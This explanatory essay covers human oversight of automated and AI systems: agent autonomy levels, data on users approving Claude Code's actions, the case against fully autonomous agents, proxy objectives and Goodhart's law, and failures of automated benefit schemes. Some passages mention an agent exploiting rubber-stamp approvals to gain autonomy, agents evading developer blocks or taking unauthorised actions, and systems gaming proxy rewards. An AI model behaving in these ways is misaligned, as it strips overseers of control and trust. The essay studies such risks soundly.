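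Reversal happens after the event, so it can work with fast systems. Shneiderman notes that trading algorithms have caused billions of dollars in losses within minutes, but that market managers can often repair the damage if they have adequate records of the trades. In his later essay he recommends the equivalent of a flight recorder for every robot. But a record alone doesn't undo an action. According to *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), whether an action can be reversed depends on the action and how practical it is to undo, not on who authorised it. For actions that nobody can undo, such as an injection, people have to rely on controls applied beforehand.

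### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

Today's AI agents make these forms of control more important because they carry out many steps alone. Most are language models with tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run programs. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts them by the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | Control left to the user |
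|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request | Makes the plan and approves any action the agent suggests |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Can edit the plan and take over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | Can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it is stuck or reaches a consequential step | Supplies passwords, approves or refuses |
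| 5 | Observer | Works alone throughout | Can read the log and use an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 3, the agent might ask the user what she wants from the report. At level 4, it picks a format and asks her only to confirm it, which is quicker for her but easier to do without thinking. They worry that users at level 4 will approve requests as a meaningless formality, and that a misaligned agent, one whose goals conflict with the user's, could exploit this inattention to gain more autonomy.

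The same model with the same tools could run at any of the five levels of autonomy, so Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. A very capable agent can consult its user before each action, and a weak one can do simple sums without involving its user. Human control therefore need not disappear as models improve. This does not show that control can remain high as autonomy increases, however, because Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user. More autonomy then means less user involvement by definition. Shneiderman uses "automation" to mean the amount of work the machine does, so part of the disagreement is over words.

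*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for organisations that build their own agents, already uses all five levels and requires stricter governance at higher ones. But adjacent levels may carry similar risks. Feng and colleagues point out that a level 4 agent that can start earning its own revenue after one simple approval poses a similar risk to a level 5 agent that needs no approval.

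They also propose grading an agent's autonomy by how much help it needs to reach a chosen score. An evaluator first runs the agent alone, then lets a user help a little more in each round until the agent reaches that score. This again seems to mix autonomy with capability. An agent that never consults anyone but makes bad mistakes would fail the first round and could then receive a lower autonomy grade than its behaviour deserves.

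### How people supervise agents in practice

The best evidence on what users do comes from Anthropic, which sells agents. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed records from Claude Code, a programming agent that by default asked users to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns (the agent's stretches of work), compared with 5% for new users.

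Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, with new users checking each action beforehand and experienced ones watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. It concludes that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and that rules should not require approval of every action. Some data now support this reply to the objection about speed.

The data are consistent with this interpretation but do not establish it. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may simply attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17%). Some of those corrections may have prevented harm, but the figures don't show how many. Programmers can also test an agent's work before anyone uses it, whereas a doctor usually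 can't test a treatment plan before using it on a patient.

Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On Anthropic's general service for developers, by contrast, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Only 0.8% of all actions there appeared irreversible, but that is about 8,000 in the sample of nearly a million. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic found that it tended to overstate human involvement.

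By August, Anthropic had less confidence in approval. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. For most paying subscribers, Anthropic changed the default from approval of each action to an automated check that blocks actions it classifies as risky. In October, it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

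A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, because most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented to them. The comparison is rough, because a plan gives people more to disagree with, including matters of taste. Still, it suggests that they exercise more judgement when they can see where the work is going than when a single command interrupts them, as one would expect if previews are a real form of control. Experiments are needed to find out how well people catch dangerous actions, because approval rates don't measure this.

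### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, oppose building systems at the top of the scale. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. They describe five levels of autonomy, based on what the developer still decides. In the simplest system, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Over the next three levels, the model takes on more decisions: which branch to follow, then which tool to use and how, then whether to continue. At the top level, the model creates the program, and Mitchell and colleagues list the system as the only party in control.

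They reached their conclusion by collecting claims about agents from research, product marketing, surveys and news reports. They sorted the claims under fourteen values, such as privacy and efficiency, and asked how more autonomy would affect each value. Risks to safety, security and privacy grew as people gave up control. For example, an agent with access to a bank account can do the user's shopping but could also empty the account.

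This method can show whether risks rise or fall, but not how large they are or how often harm occurs. Mitchell and colleagues also find no clear benefit in full autonomy, although by their own analysis an agent's usefulness as an assistant increases at every level. Their position makes more sense as a comparison. They think semi-autonomous agents offer a better balance of benefit and risk, so the last step to full autonomy adds too little to justify the danger. Some people hope that a fully autonomous general intelligence would help to end hunger or climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that even such a system should remain under some human control.

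In 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The incident is a good argument for keeping people in charge of irreversible decisions, but these people had a second source of information and enough time to consult it. A lone officer with one screen and an "approve" button might not have caught the error.

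Their argument about security is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to replace approval with limits. At the first four levels, developers control the code the agent can use, so they can, for instance, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes and runs new code may get around such a block in a way its developers never thought of. In 2026, AI laboratories reported several cases of their own agents taking actions that nobody had authorised.

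Whether full autonomy exists depends on the definition. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, maintains that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Yet programming agents write and run new code every day, which matches Mitchell and colleagues' description of the top level in their table. The disagreement is over what counts as "beyond predefined constraints". An agent that runs without permission checks is still constrained if its computer has no network connection, but on an office network it may have very few constraints.

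Developers can therefore limit what an agent can access as well as set how often it must ask a person for approval. Feng and colleagues call the first its agency and treat it separately from autonomy. A hospital might let an agent read patients' records and draft orders all night without supervision, but give it no account on the system that sends orders to the pharmacy. The agent would be highly autonomous, but a doctor would still have to send each order. This arrangement is only as safe as the barrier between the two systems, so the hospital's engineers would have to put that barrier where the agent's code cannot change it.

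## Why does an optimising system drift away from what society wants?

Limits on access narrow what an optimising system can do, but it still picks whichever remaining action scores best on its objective. If the objective leaves out something people care about, the score can rise while people become worse off. This can happen without a programming error or any intent to harm.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

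The sepsis software is typical in relying on a proxy, because a computer can only maximise something it can calculate. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of language models. Their designers want sensible replies, and predicting the next word in a text is a powerful but imperfect proxy for that.

Developers cannot easily write down everything they want from a system. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) compares this task to drafting a contract that covers every eventuality. Economists have long known that real contracts leave gaps, because people overlook things, some terms are hard to enforce, and working out every case costs too much. Developers also overlook things, and some of what people value is very hard to measure.

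A proxy can track a goal closely for years and stop doing so once somebody tries to optimise it. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Suppose that hospital wards with few recorded sepsis cases tend to provide good care, and the hospital starts paying managers to keep the number low. They can improve hygiene, which is slow, or order fewer blood tests, which takes a day. Either will lower the number, but ordering fewer tests leaves sick patients untreated, so a low number no longer reliably indicates good care.

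The AI100 panel supports its warning about benchmarks with a related result about employees, which Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom established in 1991. According to AI100's *SQ3. What are the most inspiring open grand challenge problems?*, when an employer can measure only some parts of a job, rewarding those parts can make the whole job worse because it draws effort away from the rest. The same can happen when a machine distributes the effort.

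### A wind farm that maximises energy

*SQ9. What are the most promising opportunities for AI?*, from AI100's 2021 panel, gives the example of an AI controller for a wind farm. The controller has standard objectives, such as producing a lot of energy at low maintenance cost. People also want it to spare wildlife and limit noise for the neighbours, but these goals are harder to express as numbers.

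Suppose the developers leave those wishes out. In this invented example, the farm divides 100 units of effort, spending *e* on energy and *q* on quiet and habitat, for instance by slowing the blades at night or stopping them while birds migrate. So *e* + *q* = 100. The farm's true value to everyone is √*e* + √*q*. The square roots represent diminishing returns, since a first quiet night each week means more to the neighbours than a seventh. The controller maximises *e* alone, starting at *e* = 20 and raising it by 10 units a week.

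| Week | Energy (*e*) | Quiet and habitat (*q*) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 13.42 |
| 1 | 30 | 70 | 13.84 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | 14.07 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 14.14 |
| 4 | 60 | 40 | 14.07 |
| 5 | 70 | 30 | 13.84 |
| 6 | 80 | 20 | 13.42 |
| 7 | 90 | 10 | 12.65 |
| 8 | 100 | 0 | 10.00 |

For three weeks the proxy works well. At the start, one more unit of effort on energy adds about 0.11 to the true value and subtracts about 0.06 through lost quiet, so the controller is doing what everyone would want. At *e* = 50 the gain and the loss are equal, and after that each step does more harm than good. By week 6 the farm's true value is back where it began. Almost two thirds of the fall from the peak comes in the last week, and the last unit adds 0.05 through energy but subtracts 1.00 through lost quiet and habitat. The controller follows the same rule throughout, so a good record in the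 first three weeks would have been no evidence that it was safe to leave alone.

If people review the true value every week, they will see it fall at *e* = 60 and can move the controller back to 50. If they wait eight weeks, they will find the controller at *e* = 100. By then the farm will be worth a quarter less than at the start, and the birds may not come back even if people change the setting.

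Even the weekly review is harder than it looks in the table. Between weeks 3 and 4 the true value drops by half a percent, which is too little for any survey of the neighbours to detect. With a cruder measure, the reviewers might not be sure of a fall until week 6 or 7. If they look only at energy production, they will see no problem in any of the eight weeks. They also need some information about quiet and habitat, which the developers left out because it was hard to measure. This information can probably be rougher for a check than for an objective. A count of complaints would be a poor objective, since the farm could minimise it by closing its telephone line, but a sudden rise in complaints is a decent reason to investigate.

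The formula also gives energy and quiet equal weight, but a family living beside the turbines might weight quiet three times as heavily. With that weighting, the best setting is *e* = 10, which the controller had already passed in week 0. The panel observes that it remains difficult to elicit preferences from several groups and translate them into an objective. It therefore matters who carries out the weekly review, as well as how often it happens.

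### When is an incomplete objective certain to do harm?

The wind farm could be a special case, with formulas chosen to make the point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore asked under what general conditions an incomplete objective is bound to end badly. They describe the world by *L* attributes, each of which people want more of. For a wind farm these might be energy, quiet, wildlife and low cost. Their model has four parts:

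- **Utility.** A function *U* gives the value of any state of the world to the human who designs the system. It is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- **Limits.** Only some states are possible, namely those with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* also rises with every attribute. Once resources run out, more of one thing means less of another. Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- **The proxy.** The system, which they call the robot, receives an objective that depends on only *J* of the attributes, with *J* smaller than *L*. It rises with each attribute it includes.
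- **Optimisation.** The robot changes the world gradually, always staying within the limits, until the proxy is as high as it can go.

They first prove that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its floor. If one were above its floor, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise something in the proxy and get a better score. At the wind farm, *q* goes to zero. This need not be a disaster, because people might be able to tolerate the floor.

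Their main theorem is that, under two conditions, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push utility down to or below any given level, however low. The first condition is that the possible states with utility at or above that level form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction gives a result that is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute has a sufficiently low floor, so that things can get very bad before it stops falling. Conversely, where compactness fails, some incomplete proxy exists that a robot can maximise while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

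In the proof, a state is acceptable if its utility is at least the chosen level. Compactness guarantees that one state has the highest proxy score among the acceptable states. From that state, the robot can still lower an omitted attribute and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes, which gives a higher score. No acceptable state scores higher, so the new state must be unacceptable. A robot that keeps increasing its proxy score towards the maximum will eventually pass the best acceptable score, and from then on it will visit only unacceptable states.

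Diminishing returns are the usual reason the compactness condition holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a little more of it, relative to the resources this uses up, or (∂*U*/∂*s*ᵢ) ÷ (∂*C*/∂*s*ᵢ). Given some technical assumptions, the condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as people get more of it. The wind farm has diminishing returns, but its true value has a fairly high floor of 10 because *q* cannot go below zero.

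Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that ranks posts on a website. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they include only the first two in the proxy because these are easier to measure. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. When they tried every other pair of attributes as the proxy, utility eventually fell below its starting point each time.

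The theorem describes what happens in the limit and doesn't predict how long it takes to get there. Engineers usually stop or retrain a system long before it has fully optimised its proxy. The model also assumes a fixed set of possible states, but a better turbine blade might make a new one possible, with more energy and less noise. The model is also a better fit for controllers that act on the world than for decision support. The sepsis software from the hospital ward, for example, was trained once on old records and affects the ward only if people or other software act on its scores.

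However, a small mistake in the objective can also cause a large loss. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a theorem about proxy objectives that slightly reward a step towards the goal as well as the goal itself. In the paper's example, the proxy is correct except that it gives one twentieth of the final reward for being at an intermediate step. The final reward is larger, but after pursuing it the system must spend a long time receiving little, so a system that maximises its average score stays at the intermediate step permanently. By analogy, suppose hospital software received 100 points for each patient who recovered and 5 for each blood test. If a recovery took a month and a test took an hour, ordering tests indefinitely would score much higher than curing patients. The example is extreme and was built to show what is possible, but it gives developers a reason not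 to assume that a small error in the objective will have only a small effect on behaviour.

### How often do people need to step in?

One solution Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is for the robot to leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any rise in the proxy is a real gain. The wind farm would then increase its energy output only in ways that made no more noise and killed no more birds. This works in the model, but in practice somebody has to make a machine avoid affecting a long and partly unknown list of things.

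The alternative is to revise the objective over time. At regular intervals, the human checks the state of the world and either gives the robot a new proxy or switches it off. This alone guarantees nothing, because a sufficiently wasteful robot could ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the first review. The only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add the assumption that the robot is efficient, meaning that it gives up an omitted attribute only to the extent that this helps the proxy.

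With an efficient robot, the human should choose as the proxy the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which are roughly the things she currently most wants to improve. Near the present state, any increase in that proxy then increases utility. This may not hold farther away, so she has to choose again before the robot gets there. At the wind farm, energy is the right target at *e* = 20, but at *e* = 50 energy and quiet are equally sensitive and she should stop.

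The guarantee therefore depends on how far the robot can travel between reviews, which is its speed multiplied by the time between them. That distance must be short enough to keep the robot within the region where the proxy is still good. With weekly reviews, a controller that moves 10 units a week travels 10 units unsupervised. If it moved 10 units an hour, it would reach *e* = 100 before the end of the first working day, and a weekly review would be no better than none. Faster machines need more frequent reviews, tighter limits on what they can change, or a cap on their speed.

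This procedure is easier for people than writing a complete objective, because they only have to judge what matters most right now, not list everything that could ever matter. It is still demanding, because it assumes a single human who always knows her own sensitivities and makes no errors. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave human irrationality and disagreement between people to future work. They also stress that the robot must not hinder the human from changing its objective.

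### Medical cost as a proxy for medical need

The wind farm's proxy failed only when the controller optimised it too far, but a proxy can also be wrong from the start, and more wrong for some people than for others. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) reports an example from American health care. *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a university course reader by Stoyanovich and Wood, reprints the study for data science students.

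Health systems used the algorithm to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, tools like it score about 200 million people in the United States every year. AI100's *SQ10. What are the most pressing dangers of AI?* names the product as Optum.

Since the programmes are expensive, health systems want to give places to the patients who would benefit most. No record shows who those patients are, so the health systems assumed they were the ones with the greatest needs. Future needs are not recorded either, so the developers built the algorithm to predict each patient's medical costs from the previous year's insurance claims. The goal had changed from benefit to need, and then from need to cost. Both changes probably seemed sensible, the second because sick people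 usually cost more.

Researchers can rarely examine a commercial algorithm, but Obermeyer and his colleagues had access to one's inputs, objective and scores, and to data on the patients' later health. They studied primary-care patients whom a large academic hospital treated between 2013 and 2015 under contracts that made the hospital share the financial risk of their care. The main sample contained 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients. If a patient scored above the 97th percentile, the software automatically put them forward for the programme. If they scored between the 55th and 97th percentiles, it referred them to a primary-care doctor, who received some background information and considered whether the programme would help. It did not prompt a review of patients with lower scores.

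If the score measured need fairly, Black and White patients with the same score would be equally sick on average. To test this, Obermeyer and colleagues counted each patient's active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or heart failure. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions and White patients 3.8. A Black patient had to be considerably sicker to qualify automatically, even though the AI100 panel notes that the designers had made sure the algorithm did not use race.

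The cause was the difference between need and cost. According to the panel, care for Black patients costs an average of $1,800 less a year than care for White patients with the same medical needs. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the gap to unequal access to care. In an essay in the same course reader, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus blame systemic racism for that inequality.

A casual reader would have missed this in the sample's average costs, because the hospital's Black patients cost more than its White patients, $8,442 a year compared with $7,540. But the Black patients had an average of 1.90 chronic conditions compared with 1.20, so they had 58% more conditions and only 12% more spending. They also made fewer outpatient visits and nearly twice as many emergency visits, as one would expect of people who have trouble seeing a doctor before a problem becomes urgent.

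To estimate the error's effect on patients, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They compared the healthiest White patients just above a cut-off with the sickest Black patients just below it, and swapped them whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, until the difference disappeared. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The count of conditions is itself a proxy, since it gives mild high blood pressure the same weight as kidney failure. But lab results also showed that Black patients' illnesses were less well controlled, so a better measure of need would probably not remove the gap.

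The trade publication HealthExec reports that the researchers reduced the algorithm's bias by 84% when they retrained it to predict a combination of health and cost instead of cost alone. They concluded that biases of this kind are fixable. The developers would have needed to change only what the algorithm predicted, not the type of model or the population of patients.

More testing of the usual kind would probably not have led them to that answer. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that cost looked like an effective proxy by some measures of accuracy. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* goes further and argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check, because it is a reliable, well-measured indicator of how much care people use. The score did predict cost, and its error became visible only when somebody compared it with health. A team that tests a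 system against its own objective has no reason to make that comparison.

### Predictions that change their own data

A proxy can also get worse because people act on it. If a system's output affects the records it later learns from, an early error can reinforce itself through a feedback loop. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, demonstrated this with PredPol, a program police departments use to predict where crime will occur.

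PredPol's algorithm is based on models of earthquakes. Each day, it uses only the type, place and time of past crimes to predict the next day's crime rate for every square on a map of the city. Police then send extra patrols to the squares with the highest predicted rates. The company's founders described the system as race-neutral because it used no information about individuals.

Police records, however, contain only the crimes that police learn about. To see how much this mattered, Lum and Isaac estimated drug use in Oakland, California, without using police data. They built a synthetic population, a list of imaginary residents that matched the city's demographic make-up, and used a national health survey to estimate how many of them used illegal drugs. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but in 2010 two areas where most residents were poor and not white had about 200 times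 as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm on Oakland's records for every day of 2011. It mostly flagged places where police had already made many arrests. Black residents would have faced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, even though estimated drug use was about the same. This part of the study included no feedback, because the extra patrols did not yet add anything to the records.

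In the next part of the simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and they added those crimes to the data for the following days. Compared with a run without the extra crimes, the predicted crime rate in the targeted squares rose further and further above the rate elsewhere, even though nothing in the simulation made residents commit more crime.

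A smaller example with invented numbers shows why the loop doesn't correct itself. Two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, and ordinary policing would record 10 offences a week in each. By chance, the records start at 11 for the east side and 10 for the west. Each week the software sends its one extra patrol to the neighbourhood with more recorded crime, which raises the number of offences recorded there by 20%. The east side therefore adds 12 offences a week and the west side 10, and after ten weeks the totals are 131 and 110. The software has overestimated crime in the east by no more than a fifth, but it has sent the patrol there every week. It will keep doing so, because only a patrol in the west could produce the records that would change its prediction. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) later proved with a mathematical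 model why such systems can keep sending police back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate.

The strength of the loop in a real city depends on the type of crime. Police discover most drug offences themselves, whereas victims report burglaries regardless of where officers patrol. Lum and Isaac acknowledge that many records begin with a report from the public, and that the share varies by type of crime. Their figure of 20% was an assumption, and national survey data may not match drug use in Oakland exactly. They also did not observe a police force using the program. HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, a summary from the human-rights group where Lum worked, describes what would have happened if Oakland had used it.

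Feedback loops also arise outside policing. Lum and Isaac mention Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from people's searches and predicted too many cases from 2011 to 2014. Many observers blamed Google's search engine, which had begun suggesting flu-related queries to people who did not have flu, so the model counted some searches that Google had prompted as signs of illness.

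### Is the objective at fault, or the autonomy?

Even if all of this is true, autonomy may have little to do with it. A clerk told to rank patients by expected cost would also have passed over sick Black patients. Police analysts allocated patrols by hand for years, often from the same records, and Lum and Isaac say that this also frequently led to discriminatory policing. Lum told Science News, in *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*, that there was nothing wrong with PredPol's algorithm, which had learned the patterns in its data as it was supposed to. Similarly, if the wind farm's controller neglects the neighbours, the AI100 panel blames the incorrect goals people trained it on, not the algorithm.

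The care-management study is the best evidence for this objection. The researchers removed most of the bias by changing the target, without putting a person back in charge. A hospital that had instead made a nurse approve each cost-based ranking would have spent more money and might have helped fewer patients. When a proxy is wrong, replacing it should usually come before adding human approval.

But developers will not get every objective right, for the same reasons that contracts are incomplete, so it also matters how far an error spreads before somebody notices, which depends partly on how autonomous the system is. A clerk who ranks patients by cost will sometimes come across a woman with five serious illnesses and very low bills. The clerk may ignore her, but has a chance to question the rule. Software that ranks and enrols patients without a clerk gives nobody that chance, unless somebody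 has designed it to compare the bills with the illnesses.

Speed leaves people less time to step in, as the wind farm shows. Scale repeats the same mistake in many places. When a hundred hospitals run the same software, they all misjudge the same kind of patient, so someone overlooked at one hospital will probably fare no better at the next. Clerks would apply a bad rule unevenly, and some would bend it for patients who plainly needed help. Shared software removes these differences between hospitals, which might have led somebody to suspect the rule.

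Lum and Isaac add that people could reasonably expect a police chief to justify sending patrols to one neighbourhood, but when a computer allocates them, accountability shifts to a machine that looks scientific and neutral. Policing that was already biased then gains a legitimacy it doesn't deserve, and residents may have nobody to argue with, even if the patrols go exactly where they went before.

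One weakness of this reply is that a chance to correct an error helps only if people can recognise the error. Doctors already had a say over patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, but a doctor who considers one patient at a time cannot see a pattern across fifty thousand. Only researchers with unusual access to the data found it. Scale can also make errors easier to fix. Once the developers know that cost is the wrong target, they can change it in one place for every hospital, which is much easier than changing the habits of a hundred clerks. Clerks can also bend rules in favour of people like themselves.

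Neither study measures how much autonomy adds to the harm, because neither compares the same proxy with and without a person making the decisions. The closest comparison comes from public agencies that automated benefit-fraud checks and debt collection, removing people from decisions they used to make.

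## What happened when public agencies removed the human check?

During the 2010s, Australia, the US state of Michigan and the Netherlands used software to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. Each government pursued thousands of people who owed nothing or had made an honest mistake. Courts, auditors and parliaments have since examined the three schemes closely enough to roughly separate the software's contribution from that of bad law, savings targets and poor management.

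### Robodebt

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits every fortnight, and the amount depends on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes how the Department of Human Services used to look for overpayments. The department compared the earnings people had declared with tax records and found about 300,000 discrepancies a year. Staff investigated the 20,000 or so with the highest risk, using legal powers to get information from employers. They did not investigate the rest because checking them by hand cost too much.

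In 2015 the department proposed to review every discrepancy since 2010–11, and the government included the plan in its budget. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government expected the whole package to save 1.7 billion Australian dollars over five years, most of it from this measure.

The new scheme, later known as Robodebt, removed the investigator from most cases. Software sent each recipient a letter about the discrepancy, collected the answers online and calculated the debt. If the recipient did not reply or left gaps, the software took the income that employers had reported to the tax office and spread it evenly over the fortnights. The department planned about 783,000 reviews for 2016–17, almost forty times the previous number.

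An invented example shows how averaging can create a false debt. A student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims benefits for the other half. The benefit is $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $150. She earned nothing while she was claiming, so the full $600 was correct. But the tax record gives only her total for the year, $13,000, which averages $500 a fortnight. At that income, she would have been entitled to only $425. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of $175 in each of 13 fortnights, and she receives a bill for $2,275 that she doesn't owe.

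Averaging can also err in the recipient's favour. If the same student had claimed benefits all year, averaging would have overstated her total entitlement by $975. Glenn found that some people did gain this way. When he asked how many debts were likely to be too high or too low, the department replied that it had done no modelling to estimate this.

Income averaging works for people with steady jobs. An expert who had reported to the later royal commission explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that many people on benefits don't have standard full-time hours, and that a student's working year rarely matches the tax year. One complainant, whom Glenn calls Mr S, was a security guard with irregular shifts who said he had claimed only when he had no work. When the department asked about his income for 2011–12, he confirmed the annual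 figure because it was correct, and the software averaged it into a debt of $3,777.43. He had no payslips and his former employer had gone out of business. Staff cut the debt to zero after he asked for a reassessment.

Under the old system, an investigator could have written to the employer for records. Robodebt made recipients get the records themselves, although they had no power to demand them. The department asked about earnings from as long as six or seven years before, but the tax office told people with simple affairs to keep their papers for two years.

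Glenn nevertheless concluded that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had. This conclusion deserves no weight because, as the Federal Court's judgment notes, the royal commission later found that deception involving the Department of Social Services lay behind his report. The individual complaints are still useful because they record what happened to a debt when somebody checked the person's actual earnings.

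According to the Federal Court, the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The government collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. It admitted that a debt based on averaging alone had no proper legal basis, even if the amount happened to be right.

In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that the law required officials to consider what people had actually earned each fortnight. In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document stating that the plan would need new legislation. The version that went to Cabinet weeks later stated that no legislation was necessary and did not mention averaging. The royal commission found that Morrison failed to ask why the advice had changed and so allowed Cabinet to be misled.

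From July 2015, while the software was still in development, staff applied the same averaging calculation by hand and investigated 100,000 discrepancies. Having a person in charge of each case did not make averaging lawful, but it did help those who replied, because they all spoke to an officer who could listen to an explanation and enter the right figures.

The fully automated version started in September 2016, and complaints arrived within months. An appeals tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as grounds for a debt. The royal commission considered the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality apparent by the beginning of 2017, but the government continued it until November 2019. The commission also found that the minister then responsible, Alan Tudge, used the media in a way that discouraged criticism.

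Compensation has taken much longer than the scheme lasted. A settlement in 2021 provided about $112 million. The royal commission, which reported in 2023, then uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second settlement, with up to $475 million in compensation. Most eligible people can choose between a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750 and an individual assessment. Some relatives can also claim if a Robodebt contributed to a person's death. The last payments are due by the end of July 2028, thirteen years after staff began averaging incomes by hand.

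### MiDAS

Michigan used software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to decide whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). State officials credited it with saving money, streamlining the work and rooting out fraud. Steve Gray, a law professor who helped claimants, told Michigan Public (2015) that it had replaced human adjudicators.

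According to claimants who later sued the state, the software sent a questionnaire when a claimant's records conflicted with an employer's, and a wrong answer or no answer could lead to a finding of fraud. But fraud requires an intent to deceive, which a mismatch between two records does not show. Innocent claimants who were accused faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

Between late 2013 and mid-2015, Michigan's MiDAS system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the state had re-examined some of them and found 93% of those to be wrong. The Associated Press (2017) specified that this rate applied to determinations made by the computer. According to the trade publication Government Technology, the agency admitted to about 20,000 false accusations from the period when MiDAS ran without human backup. Together, the two figures imply that the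 state had reviewed about 21,500 automated decisions.

Government Technology also reported that the agency was still reviewing about 28,000 fraud findings that people had helped make. The error rate there was lower, though still significant. This is the closest the three cases come to comparing decisions made with and without a person, and it suggests that people stopped some of the mistakes. But nobody assigned the cases at random. While MiDAS ran alone, it also processed cases dating back to 2007. CSG, a consulting firm, had warned in 2014 that such work was more complicated, partly because the data came from an older system. If the automated cases were harder, the difference in error rates overstates how much people reduced errors.

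Managers could have found the problem by checking a sample of cases, without restoring an adjudicator to every one. If the error rate was as high at the start as it was in the review, a manager who checked twenty automated fraud findings at random in the first month would have found about nineteen of them wrong. Such a check takes a few days and doesn't slow the system down.

Claimants, their lawyers and local journalists exposed the errors. In autumn 2015, about two years after the system went live, the agency announced that employees would start double-checking the system's findings. In April 2016, the state's auditor general found that the agency still needed to explain better to people why it had accused them of fraud. The 93% figure became public in December 2016, and the state later settled a class action.

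### The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare and wanted to prevent fraudulent claims. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that a risk classification model scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often in tax office's fraud witch hunt* (2022) reports that the score helped determine which parents a civil servant would check.

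A person formally remained in the process, but according to Amnesty International, the civil servant received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. An official who knows only that a family has a high risk score has little to check the score against, and may read the family's papers with undue suspicion.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all the applications from 2014 and 2018. Parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely as parents of Dutch descent to be selected for some form of supervision. The gap was larger for some kinds of checks.

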